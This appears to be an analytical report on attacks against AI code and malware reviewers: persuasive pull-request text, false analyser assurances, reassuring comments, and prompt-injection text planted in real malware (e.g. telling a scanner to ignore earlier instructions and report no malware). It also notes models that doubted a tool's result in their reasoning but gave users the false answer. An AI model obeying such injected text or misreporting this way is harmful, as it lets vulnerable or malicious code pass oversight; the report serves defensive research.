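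The only vulnerability that CodeRabbit caught every time involved eval(), a function that runs text as program code. An outsider who can supply that text can run their own commands. Programmers learn early to treat eval() as dangerous, and the call stays visible in the change even if someone writes in the description that the text is harmless. In most of the other cases, the reviewer had to work out what would happen without a missing check, which left room for an explanation in the description to make the omission seem harmless. The eval() result is only one case, but it fits the finding of Shahriar and colleagues that most kinds of context had less influence on flaws with obvious surface signs.

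### How stable the approvals were

The attack stopped as soon as a reviewer approved the pull request, so some of the approvals could have been due to chance. The researchers therefore submitted each approved version five more times. Claude Code approved it again in 76% of the reruns, and CodeRabbit in 66%.

Without persuasive text, approvals were much rarer. The researchers reran each of the 29 rejected plain reversals ten times. Claude Code approved 7 of 160 reruns (4%), and CodeRabbit approved 11 of 130 (8%). The revised descriptions therefore had a large and fairly stable effect. Approvals from the ten new descriptions written without feedback were less stable. None held in all five reruns, and the best held in three.

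The rerun rates are a better estimate than the 32 of 33 of an attacker's chance of success with a single submission to the real project. At those rates, about 23 of the 33 pull requests would pass. A vote among several runs of the same reviewer would not stop a description that passes three times out of four.

The study did not test human reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect that people would find the pull requests suspicious, which seems likely for a long proof attached to a small deletion. But a maintainer who sees a favourable automated review first may read the change less carefully. In the Claude Code tests, the attacker used the same language model as the reviewer, which might have made the arguments unusually persuasive to the reviewer. The CodeRabbit results suggest that the attack doesn't depend on sharing a model, although it took more rounds against CodeRabbit.

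### Newer reviewers

The Claude Code pipelines in the study ran on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and later models seem much harder to persuade. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with revised descriptions on 159 vulnerabilities, allowing five rounds for each. It succeeded in 13 cases (8.2%) against a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 5 and in two (1.3%) against one based on GPT-5.5. Both reviewers were easier to mislead when the attacker revised the code itself in response to the reviewer's feedback.

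The smaller number of rounds does not explain the difference for Claude, because all 17 of Claude Code's earlier approvals came within four revisions. Other differences between the tests may matter as much as the models. Gong and colleagues instructed their reviewers to inspect every part of the change independently, and the reviewers could run the code. The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if an exploit still worked against the approved version, which is a stricter standard than approval alone.

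The same test included five of the fixed stories or neutral descriptions from Melo and colleagues, each submitted as a separate attempt. At least one of the five worked in seven of the 159 cases against Sonnet 5 and two against GPT-5.5. Revising the description in response to feedback therefore gave the attacker a modest advantage over fixed text with Sonnet 5 and none with GPT-5.5.

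## False reports from analysis tools

False claims can come from a company's own tools as well as from a pull-request description written by a contributor, whom a reviewer has some reason to distrust. Some systems first run a static analyser over the code and pass its findings to a language model, which uses them as evidence in reaching its verdict.

Analysers make mistakes even when nobody interferes with them. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, with human-validated labels for 1,080 pieces of model-written code. The samples were 61% secure, but CodeQL classified 80% as secure, so it passed insecure code in at least 19% of the samples. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, which is close to the correct share, but only 65% of its individual reports matched the labels.

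*Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 preprint by Liu and Gao, tests whether models notice when an analyser's notes are false, and whether it matters what the notes claim. A false assurance is a note that a safety check exists when it doesn't, and a false alarm is a note that an existing check is missing. The study covers 916 vulnerable and patched pairs from PrimeVul, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, each one model's review of one function.

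### Six versions of the notes

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser for C and C++ so they would know which notes were true. It examines one function at a time and lists the operations that can go wrong, such as accessing an array, dividing by a variable or freeing memory. For each operation, it notes the conditions that always hold at that point and any protection that the function itself doesn't provide.

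In one example, from the multimedia software GPAC, a function uses an identifier to access memory. The vulnerable version rejects identifiers above 255 but accepts negative ones, and the fix added a check for negative values. The true note on the vulnerable version is a warning that this check is missing. The false assurance is that the check is on line 12, which contains only a return statement.

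The models audited the same functions under six conditions.

| Condition | What the notes contain | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | Nothing | 374 |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reports | 374 |
| Relevant true notes | Only operations that the fix affects | 189 |
| Irrelevant true notes | Only warnings about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance | Invented checks in place of the true warnings | 83 vulnerable |
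| False alarm | Warnings that an existing check is missing or gives no protection | 97 patched |

A model can disprove every false note by reading the function.

Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function. Any note about the identifier, true or false, might make a model focus more on that line, and comparing false notes with no notes would not have separated this effect from that of the false claim.

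The comparison still changes more than whether the notes are true, because a model that gets a false reassurance about a vulnerable function also loses the correct warning in the true note. Relevant true notes raised deepseek-chat's detection rate by 6 percentage points over no notes, though this gain could be due to chance. Losing the warning could therefore account for perhaps half of the model's 11-point drop with false reassurances.

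### The models

Liu and Gao first tested four configurations: deepseek-chat, deepseek-flash, deepseek-v4-pro and Alibaba's qwen-plus. Deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro reasoned before answering, at a low effort setting. Deepseek-v4-pro audited only 60 pairs because it was slow. They later added seven models with reasoning turned off: glm-5.2 from Zhipu AI, kimi-k2.6 and kimi-k3 from Moonshot AI, qwen3.7-plus, qwen3.7-max and qwen3.7-flash from Alibaba, and deepseek-v4.1-flash. The study includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

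### What true and false notes did to accuracy

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points for both deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Notes about irrelevant operations made no difference.

In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. Presenting the same facts as a checklist lowered the number to five or six, because the model more often called a function safe after working through the list.

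The next table compares false notes with true ones for the first four configurations. The middle column gives the percentage of vulnerable functions that the model flagged, and the last column gives the percentage of patched functions that it correctly labeled safe.

| Model | Vulnerable: true notes / false assurance | Patched: true notes / false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 / 64 | 67 / 79 |
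| deepseek-flash | 87 / 90 | 37 / 55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97 / 83 | 29 / 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 / 87 | 31 / 39 |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught one that it had missed with them. The percentage drop in detections was slightly larger for deepseek-v4-pro, but it was tested on only 29 functions, too few to rule out chance.

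Deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash cleared more patched functions, not fewer, when a note wrongly warned that a check was missing. The other two models also improved, but their gains could be due to chance.

Among the seven later models, false assurances lowered detection by 19 points each for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations.

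The 19-point drop is the largest, and the effect varied in size between samples even for the same model. Qwen-plus lost 1 point in the first set of functions and 11 in another. Deepseek-chat lost 9 and 6 points in two further sets, neither drop significant by itself. In a pooled analysis that Liu and Gao had not planned in advance, each model lost 8 points.

### Why models check alarms and accept assurances

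Suppose a model audits the patched GPAC function and reads a false warning that the code doesn't reject negative identifiers. The warning includes an operation and a supposedly missing check, so the model looks for the check at the line with that operation. It finds the check, concludes that the analyser was wrong, and now has a specific reason to call the function safe.

When the vulnerable version comes with a false assurance that the check is present, the model has no obvious reason to look for the check. It repeats the claim as fact and moves on to other operations, so the one unsafe place in the function gets the least attention.

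The written answers fit this account. Deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. Nine of the eleven configurations disputed false alarms more often than false assurances. Kimi-k2.6 disputed both at similar rates. Qwen-plus disputed assurances slightly more often, and when it did, its verdict was almost always right. These figures come from a simple search for phrases of disagreement. Two language models that labelled a sample of the answers found the same gap, and a researcher who labelled 20 of those answers agreed with both models on all of them.

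False assurances might just be harder to disprove than false alarms, because a model can refute an alarm by finding one check but has to establish that no check exists to refute an assurance. To examine this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat, in a separate request, to compare every claim with the code.

| Type of claim | Claims | Share the model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| False assurances | 251 | 76% |
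| True assurances | 203 | 2% |
| False alarms | 428 | 79% |
| True warnings | 488 | 45% |

The model rejected false assurances nearly as often as false alarms, so it could have caught most of them during the audit. It was better at telling true from false among assurances (a gap of 74 points) than among warnings (34 points).

Difficulty still seems to matter somewhat. Most functions had several false claims, and the model rejected all of them in 48 of 57 patched functions but only 36 of the matching vulnerable ones. The test also used only one model.

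The last row of the table shows that Deepseek-chat rejected nearly half of the true warnings, which makes the models' handling of alarms look less impressive. Deepseek-chat does check alarms, but it also tends to reject them. This tendency leads to the right verdict on a patched function, but it could make the model dismiss a warning about the real flaw in a vulnerable one.

Other systems handle warnings better. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether analysers' alerts were real bugs. They ran each model several times and compared the verdicts, and on one of three test suites they also had the model evaluate the reasoning behind them. Three mid-tier reasoning models recognised at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the mistaken alerts on all three suites. One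 of these models, o4-mini, could often identify the original test cases in one suite, which suggests it had memorised them. The researchers therefore rely mainly on a suite they had labelled themselves and not published.

In preliminary work by Liu and Gao, deepseek-chat made 337 claims about the structure of ordinary Python programs, such as which lines would run, and none was wrong. Results were much worse on familiar functions with small alterations, but those programs were designed to be misread. In ordinary code, the model's problem seems to be more which parts it examines than how accurately it interprets them.

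The researchers mention two other possible causes. Models trained to be agreeable may accept statements that reduce the work left to do, and a prompt about security may make warnings stand out more than reassurances. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

The prompt also told the models that the analysis was exact for the function's own code, so a model that accepted a note was partly relying on the researchers' assurance. The models got this assurance with both kinds of false note, so it can't explain the difference between them. But it may have made the models more likely to accept notes overall than they would be with a tool whose reliability was unknown.

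### Measuring the direction of the effect

False assurances showed no effect on qwen-plus's detection rate in the first set of functions, but the model tended to flag code whether or not it was vulnerable. With true notes, it flagged 88% of the vulnerable functions and cleared only 31% of the patched ones. When a model flags this much code, an assurance must be strong to make it call a function safe, and an alarm can't add many flags. Low susceptibility in such a model may only reflect its tendency to flag code.

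Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes. For false assurances on vulnerable functions, the shift is

Δ_assurance = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes),

where P is the share of functions that receive the verdict. For false alarms on patched functions, it is

Δ_alarm = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes).

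The asymmetry is the difference between the two:

A = Δ_assurance − Δ_alarm.

The asymmetry A is zero if a model follows assurances and alarms equally, and positive if it follows assurances more. Deepseek-chat's share of "safe" verdicts rose by roughly 0.1 with false assurances, and its share of "vulnerable" verdicts fell by 0.12 with false alarms, so its asymmetry is a little over 0.2.

Apart from the few answers without a verdict, each shift equals the change in accuracy with the sign reversed. The measure is useful because it compares the two directions within the same model. For qwen-plus, false assurances hardly changed accuracy and false alarms raised it by 7 points, which gives a small positive asymmetry that the detection rate alone would not show.

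The researchers acknowledge that the measure doesn't fully solve the problem of suspicious models. If a model already flags nearly every function, an alarm can't raise the number much, while an assurance can still lower it. This could produce a positive A even if the model checks nothing. But this limit can't explain why false alarms made models flag fewer functions. These decreases are the most convincing part of the result, though they are modest.

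Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing the first four sets of results, so they wrote down their hypothesis and analysis before running the seven later models. The mean asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06.

Six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry, and for five the interval excluded zero. The exception was kimi-k2.6, which flagged 79% of functions with true notes; neither kind of false note affected it. The researchers kept the registration internal until after they had collected the data, so outsiders have to trust them about the order of events.

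### Checking a claim or becoming readier to flag

Shahriar and colleagues concluded that context mainly changes how readily a model flags code. If this also held for analysers' notes, alarms should make models flag more and assurances should make them flag less, by similar amounts. Liu and Gao found that alarms often made models flag less, and argue that readiness to flag is therefore not the whole explanation when a model can check a claim against the code.

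Much of the difference probably comes from the claims. The earlier verdicts in the study by Shahriar and colleagues included no operation that a model could check, and both labels had an effect. In five of the six models that reacted as expected, an explicit "safe" label changed the detection rate by 11 points on average, and an explicit "vulnerable" label changed it by 8.

The two designs also support different conclusions. Shahriar and colleagues gave each label to both versions of the code, so they could see whether the label helped the model tell the versions apart or only changed how often it flagged code. They did not test claims about particular operations.

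Liu and Gao tested such claims, but each kind of false note appeared on only one version of the code, vulnerable or patched, because a note that a check is missing is false only where the check exists. Their study therefore can't show how the same alarm affects a model's judgments of both versions. A model that responded to every alarm by flagging code less often would get the same results on patched functions as one that looked for the check and found it.

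This is plausible. In the tests by Shahriar and colleagues, GPT 5.2 flagged fewer functions of both kinds after an explicit "vulnerable" verdict. Deepseek-chat's rejection of true warnings also supports this explanation. But its answers to false alarms typically quoted the check that the note said was missing, and relevant true notes, many of them warnings, did not lower its detection of vulnerable functions. Checking the notes against the code probably explains most of the effect for this model, with some general distrust of alarms as well.

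Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested false assurances about particular code, in revised pull-request descriptions. Those descriptions included long arguments, whereas the notes in Liu and Gao's study needed only a sentence and a line number.

### The comparison with automation bias

Liu and Gao compare the models to people who use automated aids. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

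Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured the effects of missed and false warnings on 120 medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. Without an aid, the students missed 49.1% of dangerous prescriptions. When an aid failed to warn them, they missed 77.8%. False warnings about safe medicines increased the share of those medicines that students withheld, from 7.4% to 64.3%.

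The missed prescriptions resemble the models' response to false assurances, although the prescribing aid gave no alert rather than stating that a medicine was safe. Unlike the models, the students mostly obeyed false warnings. They had to open a drug reference to check an alert, while the models were given the whole function. The students may also have thought that withholding a medicine was the safer mistake.

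Experience may also affect how people respond to false AI findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, such findings cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings. The models seem to handle false alarms more like the experienced readers. Their trust in assurances also has a human parallel, since *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine calls a case normal.

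### Production tools and other models

Liu and Gao tested the models only on isolated C and C++ functions, most of them at most 150 lines long. The flaws in the main set were mainly structural, such as access outside a block of memory or use of memory after its release. A reviewer with access to a whole project could look for a claimed check in other files, but would also have to search more places before concluding that the check was missing.

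Real analysers word their findings differently and make different mistakes. Liu and Gao suggest that their results may understate the problem, because a wrong guarantee from a production tool may be harder to disprove than one that cites an irrelevant line. But the prompt described the notes as exact, which may have exaggerated the effect, so it is hard to say whether it would be larger or smaller in practice.

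A pipeline that passes only warnings for the model to confirm or dismiss mostly gives it claims that models already check. If the pipeline also reports that a pointer is safe or a value stays within bounds, an outdated or faulty result can lead the model to stop inspecting the code where the flaw is. Liu and Gao therefore recommend checking such guarantees in a separate step before the model relies on them.

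There is some evidence that models from other companies also rely on faulty tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that 14 models received from web searches, other models and running code. In the code test, the models had to evaluate arithmetic expressions. Even on problems they had solved correctly without the tool, they adopted the altered result in 33.5% of cases on average. The four OpenAI models did so in 49% to 60% of cases.

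In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible false answers about half the time. Sometimes a model questioned the altered result in its written reasoning, or even reached the correct answer there, but still gave the user the false one. The test shows that misplaced trust in tools extends beyond the four vendors in Liu and Gao's study. It doesn't show that the asymmetry does too, because the questions were factual and arithmetic, with no "safe" or "unsafe" answers.

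## Comments that claim malicious code is safe

The author of a malicious program can also put false evidence in its comments. A computer skips comments when it runs the code, but a language model reads them along with the code.

Attackers already use such comments. Cloudflare lets customers run small programs called Workers on its worldwide network of web servers, and uses language models to help check them for abuse. In March 2026, its threat intelligence team noticed a surge in scripts that turned Workers into proxies, which relay internet traffic and hide where it comes from. According to Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), one script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages. The notices described the file as a legitimate private project that performed only routine operations.

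Cloudflare calls this indirect prompt injection. But the notices made claims and gave no instructions, so they work more like false evidence.

### A hundred scripts and seven models

To measure the effect of such notices, the team took 100 scripts that Cloudflare's blocking rules had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were phishing scripts and a third were proxies or tunnels. The team inserted 1 to 1,000 reassuring comments in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian at random points in each script, then asked seven models whether the script was malicious. Cloudflare does not name the models, but it describes three as frontier (flagship) models and four as non-frontier models, which are faster and cheaper.

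The table shows the percentage of scripts that each model flagged with English comments.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67 | 67 | 76 |
| Frontier 2 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Frontier 3 | 62 | 67 | 75 |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90 | 67 | 72 |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65 | 75 | 91 |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72 | 67 | 68 |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59 | 65 | 72 |

Twenty comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, too large a drop to be chance. The average of the seven models barely changed, from 68.0% to 67.4%, because four of them flagged more scripts. Two of the four cheaper models were among those that flagged more, so the difference between the tiers comes mostly from a single model. This weakens Cloudflare's conclusion that the effect depends on the model's tier.

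That model also had the highest detection rate without comments, despite having the smallest input limit, 376 KB. A third of the scripts were larger than 3 MB, so if the 90% covers all 100 scripts, the model flagged at least 23 of these files after reading no more than an eighth of each. Perhaps the malicious part often came early. The model may also have tended to flag large, dense files whatever they contained, in which case the comments mainly weakened that tendency. Shahriar and colleagues found that kind of shift with author names and earlier verdicts.

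Testing harmless scripts could distinguish these explanations, but Cloudflare included none. The study therefore gives no false positive rates and can't show whether comments changed any model's ability to tell malicious scripts from harmless ones.

Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls to the models, with 23 versions of each script. Seven models would need 16,100 calls and eight would need 18,400, so the averages may include an eighth model or a repeated run.

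### Why a repeated claim can incriminate

With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than with none, and the average share flagged rose to 74.6%. In an earlier Cloudflare trial, which put the comments in a single block at the top of short excerpts, large numbers of comments also mostly raised detection by the cheaper models.

A careful reader could respond in the same way. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a script is malicious after someone reads its comments are

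odds after = odds before × P(comments | malicious) / P(comments | harmless),

where each P is the probability of finding such comments in a script of that kind. Plenty of harmless scripts contain a comment that describes their purpose as routine, so one such comment should leave the odds about where they were. It may even lower them slightly if attackers seldom write such comments. A thousand notices that assure AI reviewers of a script's innocence are another matter. Harmless projects have almost no reason to include them, so the fraction becomes large and the odds rise.

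Models might also reach these verdicts through learned shortcuts, associating reassuring words with safe code and heavy repetition with manipulation. Cloudflare's term "repetition alarm" describes the outcome, but the experiment did not examine how the models reached it.

A model that flags a script because of its notices may not have found the phishing code, and it might also flag a harmless script with the same notices. Cloudflare seems aware of this risk, since it recommends comparing safety claims with what the code does, partly to avoid flagging legitimate applications for excessive documentation.

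### Comment density and file size

Cloudflare also grouped the verdicts by how much of each file consisted of comments. The average detection rate was 67.3% without comments, 53.3% where comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 77.0% between 1% and 10%. Above 25%, it was about 98% to 99%. Cloudflare concludes that claims work best when they are a tiny part of the file, and calls the range below 1% the "bypass zone".

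However, density depends on the script's size as well as the number of comments. If 20 comments take up 4,000 characters, they make up 20% of a script with 16,000 characters of code, but only 0.1% of one with 4 million. The lowest band must therefore contain a disproportionate number of large scripts, and the models missed most of the largest scripts even without comments. The next table gives average detection rates by size, in per cent.

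| Script size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 99.0 |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8 | 65.2 | 63.6 |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 72.5 |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 12.3 |

Without comments, the models detected about 96% of scripts up to 500 KB and about 32% of larger ones. If two-thirds of the verdicts in the lowest density band were for scripts over 500 KB, average detection there would be about 53% even if the comments had no effect. That share is plausible because scripts over 500 KB make up 46% of the collection, and many small scripts fall outside the lowest band once they contain more than a few comments.

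The high figures at the other end have a similar weakness. It takes fewer comments to fill a quarter of a small file, and the models caught nearly all the small scripts anyway.

Comparing scripts of similar size avoids most of this problem. Within each size class, 20 comments changed detection by −7 to +5 percentage points, and the largest drop was in a class of only three scripts. The drop of about 5 points among the largest scripts could be a real effect of sparse comments, but it is much smaller than the apparent 14-point drop in the density figures. The evidence that repetition raises detection is better because the comparison between no comments and 1,000 comments uses the same scripts.

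### The language of the comments

The language of the comments had the strongest effect with 1,000 comments. Non-frontier model 3 flagged 68% of the scripts with English comments and 82% of those with Russian comments. It described Russian comments as a sign of social engineering (manipulating people into unsafe actions). Non-frontier model 2 flagged 91% of the scripts with English comments, but 84% to 89% of those with comments in the other languages.

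| Language of 1,000 comments | Average flagged by the seven models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74.6% | 68–91% |
| Estonian | 73.3% | 65–85% |
| Chinese | 76.3% | 69–89% |
| Russian | 78.3% | 69–86% |
| Arabic | 75.4% | 67–84% |

Cloudflare interprets the differences as stereotypes that the models learned. This is plausible for the Russian result. If training data often links Russian text to malware, a model could treat the language as a warning sign, even though a comment's language doesn't affect what the code does. Such a model would also be more likely to flag harmless scripts by Russian-speaking developers, but this experiment could not measure that.

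The other patterns are weaker. Frontier model 1 flagged 76% of the scripts with English comments and 83% with each of the other four languages. That looks more like a reaction to any unexpected language than a separate bias against each. Cloudflare also reports that frontier model 2 was biased against Chinese and Arabic, but with 1,000 comments it flagged 69% and 67% of those scripts, compared with 68% for English. The same message also uses more of a model's input limit in some languages than in others, so 1,000 comments in one language may push out more code than 1,000 in another.

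### Why models miss malicious code in large files

Average detection for scripts over 3 MB was between 12% and 18%, with or without comments. This is the largest effect in the study, but it may not involve a learned shortcut, because there are two simpler explanations.

The first is truncation. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the team had to shorten 47 scripts. The largest limit among the seven models was 2.8 MB, so none of them could read a whole script from the top size class. If the team cut the malicious lines from a script, the model could not have found them.

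The other is dilution, in which the model receives the malicious lines but they are a tiny part of a long input. Many of the large scripts bundled a few lines of malicious code with big, legitimate software libraries. Cloudflare reports that models missed malicious code in such bundles even when the whole input fit within their limits. The size table can't separate dilution from truncation because the models' limits varied and every script over 3 MB exceeded all of them.

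Work on software packages supports both explanations. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of scanner with three models on 512 large JavaScript files. The scanners could analyse only 69% to 86% of the files, and the researchers counted the rest as "benign" because a registry has too many files for people to check by hand. Removing irrelevant code first, and sending only the three most suspicious parts of any file that was still too large, reduced the share of malicious files missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. *MalTotal* (2026) compared excerpts with whole files and whole projects in several programming languages. The share of malicious code missed was lowest when models saw only short, relevant excerpts, at 2% in JavaScript and zero in Python.

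Length alone can also reduce performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) added irrelevant text to questions and programming tasks for five models. Performance fell substantially even when a model could recite all the relevant information word for word, and even when the added text was only blank space. One possible reason is that models reason less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models produced a different amount of written reasoning when irrelevant text preceded mathematics problems than when given the problems alone. They identified the extra text as irrelevant and did not seem confused by it.

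An attacker who hides code in a large bundle therefore doesn't have to persuade the model of anything.

### Thornton's test of misleading comments

*Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* (Thornton, 2026) describes another experiment, in which reassuring comments had almost no effect. Thornton wrote 100 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, usually 15 to 60 lines long and each with one known vulnerability. Eight models reviewed every program both without comments and with comments meant to keep them from detecting the vulnerability. These comments claimed, for example, that a security team had approved the code or that another system checked the input. Some also told the reviewer not to report the flaw.

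| Model | No comments | Misleading comments | Detections lost | Detections gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
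| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Together, the eight models lost 48 detections and gained 53, which is about what one would expect if the comments had no effect and verdicts varied from run to run.

Thornton still writes that the comments caused 28 misses by the commercial models across three versions of the review instructions. But he ran each combination of model, program, comments and instructions only once. With the standard instructions, 14 detections disappeared and 13 new ones appeared, so many of these misses may be ordinary variation between runs. The clearest candidate for a real effect is a Java program with complicated user-permission rules, which three models missed when it contained the same comments.

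### How large an effect the test could have found

A finding of no significant difference is informative only if the test would probably have detected a real difference. Thornton used McNemar's exact test, which ignores programs on which the verdict stayed the same. If the comments have no effect, each changed verdict is equally likely to be a detection lost or a detection gained, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that such tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

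Ten losses and no gains give p = 0.002, so the test would clearly detect a drop of 10 points. Five losses and no gains give p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test could therefore have missed a drop of about 5 points, which Thornton treats as large enough to matter in practice.

These examples assume that no verdict changes the other way. This is roughly true for Claude but not for the three open models, whose verdicts changed on 22 to 29 programs each. If Llama had lost 22 detections and gained 12, a drop of 10 points, p would have been about 0.12. The test is therefore fairly strong evidence against large effects on the commercial models, but weaker evidence against such effects on each open model individually.

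Thornton also tried more elaborate comments, including fabricated review records with named reviewers and false arguments that cited real security standards. He concludes that they worked no better than the simpler ones. But he tested them on only 30 programs, so at least six verdicts would have had to change in the same direction for the difference to be statistically significant. These programs were also easier than the rest, and three of the five commercial models had caught every flaw in them when there were no comments.

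The scoring may have counted some missed flaws as detected. A program marked a flaw as detected if the model's answer contained a keyword for that type of flaw. Some misleading comments used the same words, so a model that repeated a comment while calling the code safe could have received credit. In a small audit of answers about code with the elaborate comments, this happened in one of 14 cases.

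### What could reconcile the results

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Twenty comments barely changed Cloudflare's average, and Thornton's comments did not change his. The disagreement is over the one model Cloudflare found susceptible. A general weakness of cheaper models doesn't seem to explain that model's susceptibility, since Thornton's weakest model was no easier to mislead than his strongest.

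The type of judgement may matter more. If a database query includes a visitor's text without any protection, a comment that denies the flaw contradicts code the model can read. But whether a proxy script is abusive depends partly on who uses it and why, so nothing in the code can disprove a comment that describes it as a private, legitimate project. Melo and colleagues found a similar difference in pull requests, where false claims were more effective if the agent could not compare them with the changed lines.

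Thornton's programs were also short, and the commercial models found nearly all the flaws in them, so there were few borderline cases where a comment could change the result. Most of the flaws they missed were problems such as race conditions, in which the order of events makes code unsafe. Shahriar and colleagues found that most kinds of context had larger effects on the detection of flaws that take reasoning to find. Their samples came from real projects, and the reassuring information came with the request instead of inside the code. Models may have learned to give less weight to comments in particular, because comments in real projects often no longer match the code.

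Neither Cloudflare nor Thornton revised the comments after a model rejected them. Alexopoulos and colleagues did revise rejected pull-request descriptions, and this succeeded where fixed templates had failed. *ALIBI* (2026) reports high success for adaptive comments against four research detectors, though it covers one type of flaw and counts only flaws that the detectors had already found. Low success with fixed comments therefore gives little assurance that an attacker who can test many versions in private would also fail.

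## Malicious software that carries text for AI scanners

Other malware carried text for an AI reviewer before the scripts that prompted Cloudflare's experiment did. Since June 2025, security companies have found such text in a Windows program, npm and PyPI packages, and a backdoor for Apple computers.

Anyone who opens these files can confirm that the text is there. Its purpose has to be inferred, though this is usually easy. Most of the companies did not test whether the text misled a scanner. Their reports also cover only malware that someone caught, so they can't show how often such text has worked.

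### The first samples, in 2025

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a program that its author had apparently named Skynet. According to Check Point's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained instructions for any AI model that read it to ignore earlier ones and answer that it had found no malware. These instructions are plain prompt injection, since they don't describe what the code does.

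Check Point says it can only speculate about the author's motive. The program looked unfinished: it read private login keys but printed them on the screen instead of sending them anywhere. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage and continued their analysis. The test covered only one clumsily worded passage and two models, so it is weak evidence about how better-written attempts would perform.

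The next case was an npm package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in December. It posed as an add-on for ESLint, a popular tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, but contained none of these checks. When a developer installed it, it collected the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker.

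The security company Koi found that version 1.2.1 also contained a line of text that the program never used. It combined an instruction for the reader to forget everything it knew with a false claim that the code was legitimate and had passed internal testing.

Koi does not know whether the line ever misled a security tool. Koi's own scanner looks for text aimed at AI tools and flagged the package because of the line. But detecting this malware did not require a language model, since OpenSSF Package Analysis, an automated scanning project, had already identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024. Vulnerability databases recorded only that version, so developers who installed a later one got no warning, and npm removed none of them. By December 2025, almost two years after the OpenSSF finding, the package was still available and had been downloaded 18,988 times.

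### The Hades packages of June 2026

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that has spread through npm since September 2025. It steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. Datadog's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) describes what appears to be its complete source code, which was briefly available on GitHub on 12 May 2026. Others copied it before GitHub removed it. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* notes that later attacks are harder to attribute because anyone could now reuse the code.

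A wave of attacks called Hades reached PyPI on 8 June. The Hacker News (2026) counts 37 malicious wheels (ready-to-install Python files) across 19 packages. Each contained a small file that Python reads whenever it starts. This file downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run a disguised script that stole credentials. The attackers used stolen credentials to publish at least some of the wheels, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-235* (2026) records for the package ppkt2synergy. So those releases appeared under names that users had reason to trust.

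The JavaScript file began with a long comment. According to the security company Socket, whose analysis Schneier (2026) quotes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, the comment contained fake system instructions and content likely to trigger a model's safety rules. Schneier says the text was about nuclear and biological weapons. The comment did not affect the theft.

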